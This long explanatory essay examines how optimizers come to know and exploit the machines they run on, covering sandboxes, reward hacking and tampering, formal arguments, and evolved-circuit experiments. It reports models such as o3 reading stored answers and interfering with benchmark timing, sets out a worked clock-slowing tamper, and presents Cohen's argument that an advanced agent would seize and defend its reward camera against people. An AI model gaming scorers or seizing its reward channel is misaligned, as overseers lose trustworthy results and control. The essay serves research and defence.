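# How optimizers acquire and use knowledge of the machines they run on

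## What lies beneath the interface, and what it means to know it

An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores well on a measure. Examples include evolution, gradient training, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights) to make its outputs score better, and a software agent that compares several plans and picks the best. People give an optimizer its task through an interface, meaning the inputs it is supposed to read and the actions it is supposed to take. The software and hardware that run the interface can do much more than the interface offers, and many kinds of optimizers, from evolved circuits to language models, have sometimes used these extra capabilities. This raises three separate questions: when optimizers do this, how much they know about the machine, and what makes them act on that knowledge.

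*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the word "optimizer" more strictly, for a system that internally searches for options that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer in this sense because its designer did the searching. The agent that training produces may resemble the cap or the designer, and its behaviour alone doesn't settle which. It is similarly hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent knows something.

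### The layers under a task

A language model that has to repair a faulty program, for example, reads text and issues commands. The environment program runs just beneath this interface, carrying out the commands and returning the results as more text. The scorer, often a test script but sometimes another model or a person, turns the agent's behaviour into a score. The operating system runs below these programs and shares out processor time, memory and disk space. A container or virtual machine usually isolates this setup from everything else the computer does. The hardware is at the bottom, with its chips, clocks and power supply. The substrate is all of these together, including whatever runs the agent itself.

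Engineers deliberately hide each layer from the one above. *Introduction to Operating Systems* (Arpaci-Dusseau, 2020) explains that this lets a programmer build a large program without thinking about logic gates, and a chip designer build a processor without thinking much about transistors. Hiding layers also protects users' data. If any program could read any part of the disk, nobody's files would be private, so the hardware restricts ordinary programs to a "user mode" and reserves full control for the kernel, the core of the operating system. To access the disk, a program must make one of a few hundred fixed requests to the kernel.

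The illusion can be very good. In one of the textbook's demonstrations, two copies of a small program run at once and report the same memory address for a number each one stores, yet the two numbers increase independently. The operating system maps each program's addresses to physical memory separately, and neither copy has access to the mapping.

*The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) states that "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." For example, reading a large table of numbers row by row or column by column gives the same numbers, but one order can be far slower because of how the memory underneath fetches its data. The layer below can also change a program's answer. *Introduction to Operating Systems* has a program in which two workers each add one to a shared counter 100,000 times. The total should be 200,000, but one run gave 143,012 and the next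 gave 137,298. Adding one takes three machine instructions, and some additions were lost when the two workers' instructions interleaved. Neither program broke any rule, yet the behavior of both revealed something about the layer below. Engineers use the term "side channel" when information gets out through timing, heat, power use or shared parts.

### Fences, and which machine they surround

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program or agent can reach. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts these limits along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox keeps it off the host computer, and what it can contact over the network.

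A container is a lightweight sandbox. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that each application gets its own view of the operating system and can see and affect only itself, but all the containers on a host rely on the same kernel. On Linux, the kernel isolates containers by splitting its lists of files, processes, users and network connections into separate pieces. *Security Assurance Requirements for Linux Application Container Deployments* (Chandramouli, 2017) notes that some resources, including devices, were not split this way at the time.

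A virtual machine goes further and simulates a whole computer. The glossary entries *Virtual Machine (VM)* and *hypervisor* from NIST, the US standards institute, define it as a complete stack of virtual hardware, guest operating system and applications, with a hypervisor controlling the flow of instructions to the physical hardware. A program in a virtual machine therefore uses that machine's own kernel, and a fault in that kernel doesn't by itself expose the host. That is why UK AISI provides virtual machines for its high-risk tests, alongside containers for other work. Containers also often run inside virtual machines.

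Talk of an AI system "escaping" tends to confuse two computers, the one that runs the model's weights and computes its next word, and the one that runs the commands the model issues. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the model and its harness (the loop that passes the model's requests to its tools) the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands". Anthropic first kept the harness, session log and sandbox in a single container. That put code the model wrote in the same place as access credentials, so the company moved the harness out and made the credentials unreachable from the sandbox. UK AISI uses a similar separation, with its test framework outside the sandbox sending commands in.

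An agent that escapes its sandbox therefore reaches the computer that hosts its tools, or the network around it. It can do plenty of harm there, but it still has no direct access to the chips that hold the weights. Most published cases involve the computer that hosts the tools.

### Using the machine and knowing about it

In blind exploitation, an agent benefits from its substrate without representing it at all. Training keeps whatever behaviour scored well, and exploiting a simulator bug can score as well as using a skill. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) says that simple early systems found high-scoring behaviours "more or less by accident". One such system, a virtual body, used a bug to scoot along the ground instead of learning to walk. There is no reason to think that its controller represented the simulator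 or the bug.

Another kind of knowledge is stored in a language model's weights. A model trained on manuals and source code may be able to explain how a container differs from a virtual machine, or guess where a test script is likely to be, before it has ever used a computer. An agent can also learn about its machine at run time by listing a folder, reading a settings file or timing an operation. This counts as environment probing when it goes beyond what the task needs.

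A single success looks much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to take the tools away, or change the machine and watch what happens.

| | Questions with the tools switched off | The tester changes the machine | Log of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind exploitation | No sign of knowledge | The trick fails until further training finds a new one | No inspection |
| Knowledge in the weights | Correct answers about machines of this type | The agent acts on the old assumption, at least at first | Action without looking |
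| Knowledge found at run time | No answers about this particular machine | Behaviour follows the change | Inspection, then action |

Two cases with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, show the contrast. In the first, the evaluation group METR gave o3 a programming-contest task. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), in many runs o3 assumed that the answers were on the machine and wrote code to read them, but there were none. The assumption was probably already in the model's weights, and METR suspects that o3 acquired it by reward hacking during training.

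*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to pick certain identifiers out of a 50-megabyte log, a task that takes about eight steps to do honestly. The agent looked through the task folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions never mentioned, and copied them. Without that folder, the same agent solved the task honestly, so whether it cheated depended on what was on the machine.

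Mixtures are common, I would guess the rule for language models.

In a typical reasoning trace from Thaman's tests, the model notices a folder of metadata and reasons that it probably holds precomputed summaries. The model found the folder by looking, but its guess about the contents came from training. Among models that show their reasoning, only 72% of the exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, and a written rationale may not reflect what drove the choice. Changing the machine is therefore a better test than reading the traces.

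Knowing the machine is also separate from knowing what its owners want. METR points out that an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game had no general knowledge of how people meant the game to be played, so it could not know that it was cheating. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

### Hacking the reward and tampering with it

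Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the scorer, its inputs or its records instead of doing the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a similar distinction between "gaming" a badly specified reward and interfering with the process that computes it. The boat in the racing game circled to collect power-ups and never finished the race. This was hacking without tampering, because the boat only took actions within the game.

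The o3 run that copied its answers from a stray file didn't tamper either, since the scorer worked as before, but it did go outside the intended interface. So an agent can exploit its substrate without tampering, and some reward hacking doesn't involve the substrate.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three forms of tampering: rewriting the code of the reward function, influencing the people whose feedback trains a reward model, and manipulating the reward function's inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that plenty of gaming involves no manipulation of inputs. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, but not tampering, which bypasses or changes the reward model however good it is.

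### Four conditions and a clock

Training produces an agent that exploits its substrate when four conditions hold: the agent has access to a layer of the substrate, it discovers by luck or insight what the layer allows, using the layer benefits the agent, and training reinforces that use so that it becomes more frequent.

Suppose an agent has to speed up a program that sorts a customer database. The scorer has already recorded the original program's time as 40 seconds. It divides that by the new time, which it reads from a clock in the agent's sandbox that the agent can change. An honest rewrite that runs in 10 seconds scores 4. The agent could instead tamper with the scorer's input by leaving the program alone and slowing the clock to a hundredth of its proper rate, so that the clock shows 0.4 seconds and the score is 100.

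Now suppose that training is a crude form of selection that tries many variants of the agent and copies each into the next round in proportion to its score. If a share *x* of the variants slow the clock and the rest rewrite the program, the next round's share is 100*x* / (100*x* + 4(1 − *x*)). If one variant in a thousand slows the clock at first, the share rises from 0.1% to 2.4%, then to 38%, then to 94%. Gradient training is messier, but it too can strengthen a trick that no variant understands. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) predicted that an agent that finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop".

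Real agents have done much the same thing. METR reports that o3, when asked for a fast program for a graphics chip, returned an answer that the scorer had already computed and interfered with the timing, so that its program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for such programs, also records agents writing code that bypassed the timing. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers another type of AI chip, lists tampering with timing functions as a known hazard and includes defences against it in its specification.

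Removing access is the most direct remedy. If the clock runs on a computer that the agent's commands cannot reach, the agent can improve its measured time only by making the program faster. Thaman tested a package of measures, including reduced file access, protected scoring files and stricter checks, and the exploit rate across 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The package did more than restrict access, so the whole drop can't be attributed to that restriction, but reduced file access alone cut exploits by about 37%.

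If no agent discovers how to change the clock, the share of agents that do so starts at zero and stays there, however large the reward. That protection weakens once an agent can read the code that scores it. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common in research tasks as in general software tasks, perhaps because the agent could see the entire scoring function there. METR also acknowledges that the research tasks were harder and that the agents ran in a different harness, so the figure is suggestive at best.

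A second clock that the agent can't reach would remove the benefit of changing the first, because the scorer could compare the two readings and give zero when they disagree. In the selection example, the clock-changers would then disappear in a single round. The benefit also depends on how hard it is to do the task honestly. Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, and the median number of tool calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The small increases mean little individually, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise in every model.

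If developers detect and discard every run with an altered clock before the agent learns from it, an occasional variant may still slow the clock, but training no longer makes the habit spread. The closest thing to a test of this is Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. One then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring attempts, and exploited its tasks in 13.9% of cases. The other then learned mainly from worked examples and did so in 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence of an association but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

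Reinforcement is no longer necessary when a finished model pursues a goal at run time. If the model is told to get the reported time as low as possible, access, discovery and payoff are enough: it can change the clock, it sees that it can, and doing so serves the goal. Hubinger and colleagues observe that once training ends, a model's outputs no longer depend on the training objective. METR's tests gave the models no reward for their scores, and METR interprets the cheating it saw as a habit from training that carried over to similar tasks. A model might also work out the trick afresh from its goal and what it knows about clocks. The log of a single run would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires the training record or a second model that never had the chance to learn the habit.

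## What formal arguments predict

Theorists worked out why an agent might interfere with its own reward before any real agent could do much of it. In the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, an agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards. The agent is outside the environment and its actions cannot alter the channel that carries the reward, but this separation is not guaranteed for real agents.

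### An agent that can edit its inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave an ideal agent a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's senses. At every step the agent picks an ordinary action and a short program, which the box uses to rewrite the next observation before the agent receives it. The agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical learner that weighs every computable explanation of what it has observed and picks the action with the best expected future. No computer could run AIXI, but it helps in working out what an agent would do if it were not limited by its intelligence.

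A reinforcement learner's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 forever. Suppose the agent gives probability *P* to the box being real and expects honest work to pay *r* per step on average if it is. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since it pays 1 if the box is real and at worst nothing if it isn't. Honest work is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes that it pays the full 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

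*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*).

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, the agent switches to the box by the time it is 71% sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it switches by the time it is 91% sure. A higher average delays the switch, but for any average below 1, the agent switches once it is confident enough that the box exists.

The result also holds for some agents that don't seek rewards. An agent whose goal is to observe a certain outcome can feed itself the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. One that tries to predict its inputs can make them trivially predictable. The only agent in the paper that leaves the box alone is a knowledge-seeker, which looks for observations that rule out as many explanations of the world as possible. It doesn't use the box because it learns nothing about the world from data it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker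 may be the best basis for general AI, although it has no particular reason to do anyone's task.

In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also change the agent's code. In one special case, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that gets no reward. An optimal reward-maximizer with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. An agent that tampers with its reward might therefore stay active afterwards to protect its code.

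Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments", and prove them only where they can. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. Of the four conditions for exploiting a substrate, they assume access and discovery, and derive what follows from the payoff.

### An agent that its environment computes

In the 2011 setup, the agent's code could change, but an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still ran it. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed that machine and made the environment do the computing. Their formula for the agent's value is short:

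*V*(past) = Σ *ρ*(next | past) × [*γu*(past, next) + *V*(past, next)]

"Past" is the series of states the agent has been in so far, including its program and memory, and the sum runs over every possible next state. The term *ρ* is the probability that the world produces that next state given the past, *u* measures how good the result is, and *γ* sets how much each moment counts. The formula has no separate terms for actions and observations, because the agent acts by being run as part of the world. The designers choose only the initial program, up to a maximum length.

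An embedded agent can in principle predict and improve the physical device that computes it. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI cannot, because its definition places its computation outside the world. An embedded agent may have as much reason to learn about its processor as about anything else that affects its score.

Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent scores 1 for every step on which a certain pattern of cells, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart, so the best initial program may have to learn to avoid them. The score defines which program is best, but that program may contain no description of the score. It could resemble Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without representing that goal.

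Nobody can solve the formula for our world, and Orseau and Ring acknowledge that we know far too little about *ρ*. Others have turned parts of the problem into research questions. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start by observing that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separate from its environment. In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares asks how an agent could use its senses to infer a universe that contains and computes it.

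### Where the incentive sits

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Tom Everitt and colleagues set aside the ideal agent and asked which designs give an agent a reason to tamper with its reward. They used causal influence diagrams, in which each decision is a square, each reward is a diamond and everything else is a circle. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows run to each decision from whatever the agent can observe when making it.

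A simple diagram has a square for the agent's action, a circle for the state of the world, and a diamond for the reward. An arrow runs from the action to the state, and another from the state to the reward. This is the path the designers intended, in which the agent gets its reward by changing the world. But the reward function is also a program stored somewhere. If the agent can change that program, the diagram needs another circle for the reward function, with an arrow coming in from the action and an arrow going out to the reward. This adds a second route from the action to the reward, which bypasses the task.

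In a causal diagram, an agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. This holds however capable the agent is. A path shows only that an incentive is possible, because the actual probabilities and rewards might leave the agent nothing to gain from influencing that thing.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. It gets corrected if the agent walks over a tile that represents the user. Two other tiles switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The best policy depends on the design:

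| Design | How the agent evaluates its plans | Best policy in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | By the reward it will actually receive | Sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, with changes foreseen | By today's reward function, knowing that a changed one would steer its later actions | Avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks |
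| Current reward function, with changes ignored | By today's reward function, as if it would always stay in force | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | By its best estimate of what the user intends, with the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user first, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | By the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy | Collects diamonds |

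The agent that foresees changes gains nothing from a more generous reward function, because it evaluates the future with its current one. But changing the function would change the agent's later actions, which affect the world. This leaves an indirect path on the diagram, so the agent protects its mistaken reward function from correction by the user. Planning as if the function will never change removes the indirect path too. The two learners at the bottom still have an incentive to find out what the user wants, which is usually welcome but could lead to forceful interrogation.

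An agent can also tamper with the reward function's input. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. Bill Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes defining the agent's goal over its model of the world instead of its raw observations. Fake diamonds then don't help, because the agent's model represents them as fake. This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent without one will have simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function has to be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, or the agent may find beliefs that the function misinterprets.

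These guarantees rest on assumptions that real computers don't fully meet. One is that the reward function is "private", meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A scorer that shares a machine with its agent is only approximately private, because it uses memory and processor time and may leave files behind. Everitt and colleagues also leave others to turn the designs into practical training methods. They doubt that isolating or encrypting the scorer will work indefinitely as agents improve, so they look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

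### The box and the camera

The grid agents already know how their rewards arise. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask what an agent would conclude if it had to learn this from experience. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the display, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward.

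In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes an agent that gets its reward from a camera pointed at a number on a box. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed. Its reward could equal the number on the box, or it could equal the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, and the agent will conclude that its reward depends on what the camera sees.

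Even if the designers added a button that marks such readings as invalid, the agent's history would also fit the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button.

The full argument depends on six assumptions. A language model that writes software is a fair test case for them. The quality of the program corresponds to the number on the box, and a test script corresponds to the camera.

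1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen imagines an agent that gets 50 plays at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, and so has to work out quickly what each game rewards. Current language models have much of this ability, as o3's search for stored answers suggests.

2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and runs a test when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose honest work pays 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would pay 1, and the test costs one step's pay. With *N* steps left afterwards, the test is worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 1.5/*N*. That is 30% with five steps left and 0.15% with a thousand. Coding agents often run cheap checks before they commit to a plan, so they partly meet this assumption. A chatbot that answers one question has almost no future to plan for.

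3. The agent isn't heavily biased towards the box hypothesis from the start. Cohen thinks that a chess program would be, because "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on planet Earth that simulates chess. Language models have no such excuse. They have read a great deal about test scripts, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity to what they already represent.

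4. The test is cheap. That depends on the agent's permissions and on whether it can see the result. When developers train a language model by reinforcement, the reward usually goes to the program that adjusts the weights and never appears in the model's input, so the model can't read off what its experiment earned. A coding agent that can edit the test script and rerun it does see a result.

5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. The achievement here is lasting control over what the camera sees. An agent that can only move chess pieces probably has no route to it. A coding agent with network access has far more options, and a strict sandbox takes many of them away.

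6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win. The weaker side is the people who would try to stop the tampering. No published test shows a model winning that contest outside a simulation, and the argument concerns agents far more advanced than today's.

If all six hold, the agent takes control of the camera and defends it. Cohen argues that the agent would have no reason to stop strengthening its defenses, because cutting the risk of an interruption from one in a million to one in ten million still raises its expected reward. In an article republished by The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

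Current coding agents meet the assumptions about knowledge better than those about power, and they fit the setup least well. Cohen's agent chooses every action to maximize its future reward, whereas a language model receives no reward once its training is over. It does have a substitute, such as a test result that it can read and has instructions to improve. The test can then pass when the program doesn't work, just as the camera can read a different number from the one the box shows.

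### What a competent agent must know

Cohen and colleagues assume that an advanced agent models its surroundings, and Jonathan Richens and colleagues have proved versions of this assumption. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt, shows that any agent that can keep doing well at a decision task when the environment changes must have learned a causal model of whatever generates its data, regardless of its architecture or training. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only memorized a trick for one machine, because that agent would fail when a tester altered the machine.

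*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can recover a model of the environment from the choices alone of an agent that can pursue many different goals. The proof assumes that the agent observes the environment fully and performs within a set margin of the best possible on a wide range of simple goals.

Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some fixed probability. An experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. The experimenter then raises *k* from zero until the agent's choice flips. If it flips near 30, the probability is about 0.3. More pulls give a more precise estimate, and repeating the procedure for every action in every state yields a full model of the environment. The agent's policy must therefore have encoded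 that information, although the proof doesn't show where or how the agent stores it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their environment. It also shows that compound goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover a model from less general agents. An agent that aims only at the next step does not need such a model.

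These theorems cover the substrate only where it affects how well the agent achieves its goals, so they don't prove that a capable agent must understand its hardware. If a set of tasks runs identically in a container and in a virtual machine, the same policy is best in both, and the agent's choices could not reveal which one it is in. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

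When a lower layer does affect the outcome, the theorems apply to it as they do to any other factor. For example, an agent that reliably gets correct totals from programs like the textbook's shared counter has to encode something about how the two workers' instructions interleave. An agent that gets high scores under many different scorers probably has to encode how the scorers differ. The theorems don't imply that either agent will tamper, because they cover only what an agent knows, not how it uses that knowledge.

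### Training reinforces only what the agent tries

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), on the blog TurnTrout, is the best-known objection to the tampering arguments. Turner thinks training usually won't produce an agent that pursues reward. He sees reward as a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens the robot's habit of noticing trash and picking it up. The robot might later learn what the button does, but seizing it wouldn't get any trash put away and would only train the robot to press buttons.

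The policy gradient, a common family of training methods, makes the point precise. The agent's weights *θ* give every possible attempt a probability *π*. After each attempt, the training program changes the weights by

*α* × (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *π*(attempt),

where *R* is the reward, *b* is a typical reward for comparison, *α* is a small step size, and the last term is the direction that makes this attempt more likely. If the agent never makes an attempt, its reward never enters the formula.

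In the earlier sorting task, slowing the clock scores 100 and an honest rewrite scores 4. If a single weight controls the probability *p* that the agent slows the clock, through the usual S-shaped curve, the average push on that weight is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) × 96. This product is 24 when *p* is one half, about 0.1 when it is one in a thousand, and about 10⁻¹⁰ when it is one in a trillion. At one in a trillion, a thousand attempts would almost certainly include no tampering, so training on them would give no push towards it.

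Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner argues that these theorems assume far more exploration than is realistic, since an agent that tried every action at least once in the real world would soon destroy itself. Selection for high reward also doesn't guarantee an agent that seeks reward. Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, but most people don't organize their lives around that goal.

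Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods without a planning model and accepts that AIXI would tamper. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this dispute is about wording, because a training algorithm can push the weights towards higher reward without producing an agent that pursues reward. The more an agent searches at run time for plans with high predicted reward, the less reason Turner's objection gives to doubt that it would tamper.

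### The odds of a first success

How much protection the objection gives depends on how likely the agent is to find the trick by chance. Some exploits require a long, exact series of inputs. Among them are some video game exploits that achieve arbitrary code execution, which means making the game run instructions that the player supplies. Suppose an exploit needs 20 exact inputs on a controller with 12 buttons and gives no reward until the last one. Only one of the 12²⁰ (about 4 × 10²¹) possible sequences works. A player trying a billion random sequences a second would need more than 100,000 years on average to find it.

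A learner with some idea of what to press is in a very different position. If it picks each correct input with probability 0.5, it succeeds about once in a million tries. At 0.9, it succeeds about once in eight. The average number of tries also depends heavily on the length of the exploit:

| Chance of the right input at each step | 3 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 (random) | 1,728 | 4 × 10²¹ | 9 × 10⁵³ |
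| 0.5 | 8 | 1 million | 10¹⁵ |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 8 | 194 |

Random search can find short exploits without any insight, and it can find long ones if it is rewarded along the way. If each correct input raised the score a little, the search could find the inputs one at a time, and a 20-input exploit would take at most 240 tries. The number of tries becomes astronomical only when the exploit is long, the reward comes all at once, and the learner starts with no prior knowledge.

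Having read about earlier exploits may give language models a good chance of getting each step right before reinforcement learning begins. If one attempt in eight succeeds, a batch of 64 contains about eight successes, which is plenty for a policy gradient to amplify. With the same reward and training algorithm, an agent can therefore learn to use a trick routinely or never discover it, depending on what it knew beforehand.

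Turner has since revised part of the objection. In the 2022 essay, Turner argued that agents wouldn't think about reward early in training, so training would have no such thoughts to strengthen. In a later post on TurnTrout, Turner writes that this overlooked language models, which already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts and may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

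By the post's test, Turner would be wrong if standard training, with no instruction to maximize reward, produced a system that met two conditions. The system would have to choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time across varied settings, and it would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. A model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test would not count, but one that slowed the clock in most of its tasks might.

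## Evolution experiments in circuits, simulators and program search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and makes the next generation by copying the better candidates with small random changes. It doesn't plan and has no model of the world, so if its designs make use of the machine they run on, foresight can't be the explanation.

### A circuit that used the silicon

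In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real chip (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. A string of 1,800 bits configured the 10 by 10 corner of cells that Thompson used.

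The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task impossible under those conditions. A cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, while the tones' cycles are about 100,000 times longer.

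Each generation had 50 circuits. The computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit survived unchanged, and the other 49 places went to offspring, mostly from the higher-ranked circuits. In the first generation, the best circuit gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 the output was clean.

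There are about 10⁵⁴² ways to set 1,800 bits, and the algorithm tried roughly 250,000 of them over 5,000 generations. It could succeed because the score rewarded small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he scored only whether the voltage was above or below the chip's threshold for a logical 1.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. One cell's function fed no other cell, yet freezing it made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

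Chip designers treat a logic cell as a switch that is either on or off. Physically, it is a group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and designers follow strict rules, such as using a shared clock, so that they can ignore the variation. The evolutionary algorithm followed no such rules. Thompson writes that evolution "does not 'know' that this was the intention" of the chip's designers.

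Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit measured time. Its output changed only when the input dropped from high to low. Within 200 billionths of a second of that drop, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. But while the input was high, the circuit seemed to do nothing. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and a detector for very brief pulses found none. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips.

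The circuit depended on a physical property that the people who had evolved it could not identify. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or drained while the input was high, and that this affected how one part of the circuit oscillated afterwards. They were better able to explain the unconnected cells, which lay on or beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical. Interfering with these cells had much the same effect as changing the signals' delays.

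The evolved circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution, the chip stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the windows on a cool evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones flickered a small part of the time.

Moving the circuit produced the results we would expect from blind exploitation. In a different area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in that area, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

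### An oscillator that was a radio

Layzell also built a circuit board on which an evolutionary algorithm could connect transistors through programmable switches. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set an oscillator's timing with a capacitor, but this one had to work with ten transistors and no capacitors.

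Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, amplifying signals from nearby computers that happened to stay steady for the two milliseconds while the scorer took its samples. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Many of the non-oscillating circuits had such sensitive inputs that their output voltage rose when someone's hand came near. The reward that Layzell had added to get the search started also raised the scores of circuits that amplified outside signals.

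Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope used to measure them was plugged in, because it gave them an electrical path to ground. Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again after the computer reloaded them, with the iron on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency of a typical oscillator by as much as 30%.

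Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which signals can affect which parts. They are right about radio waves, since a simulated circuit can't pick up a signal that nobody simulated. But a simulator is also a program, and evolved designs can exploit its bugs.

### Bugs in simulators, memory and files

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs, virtual creatures and robots. Several involve the software that runs the task.

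In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake an aircraft smoothly as it landed on a carrier. Near-perfect controllers appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the space the simulator had for it and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

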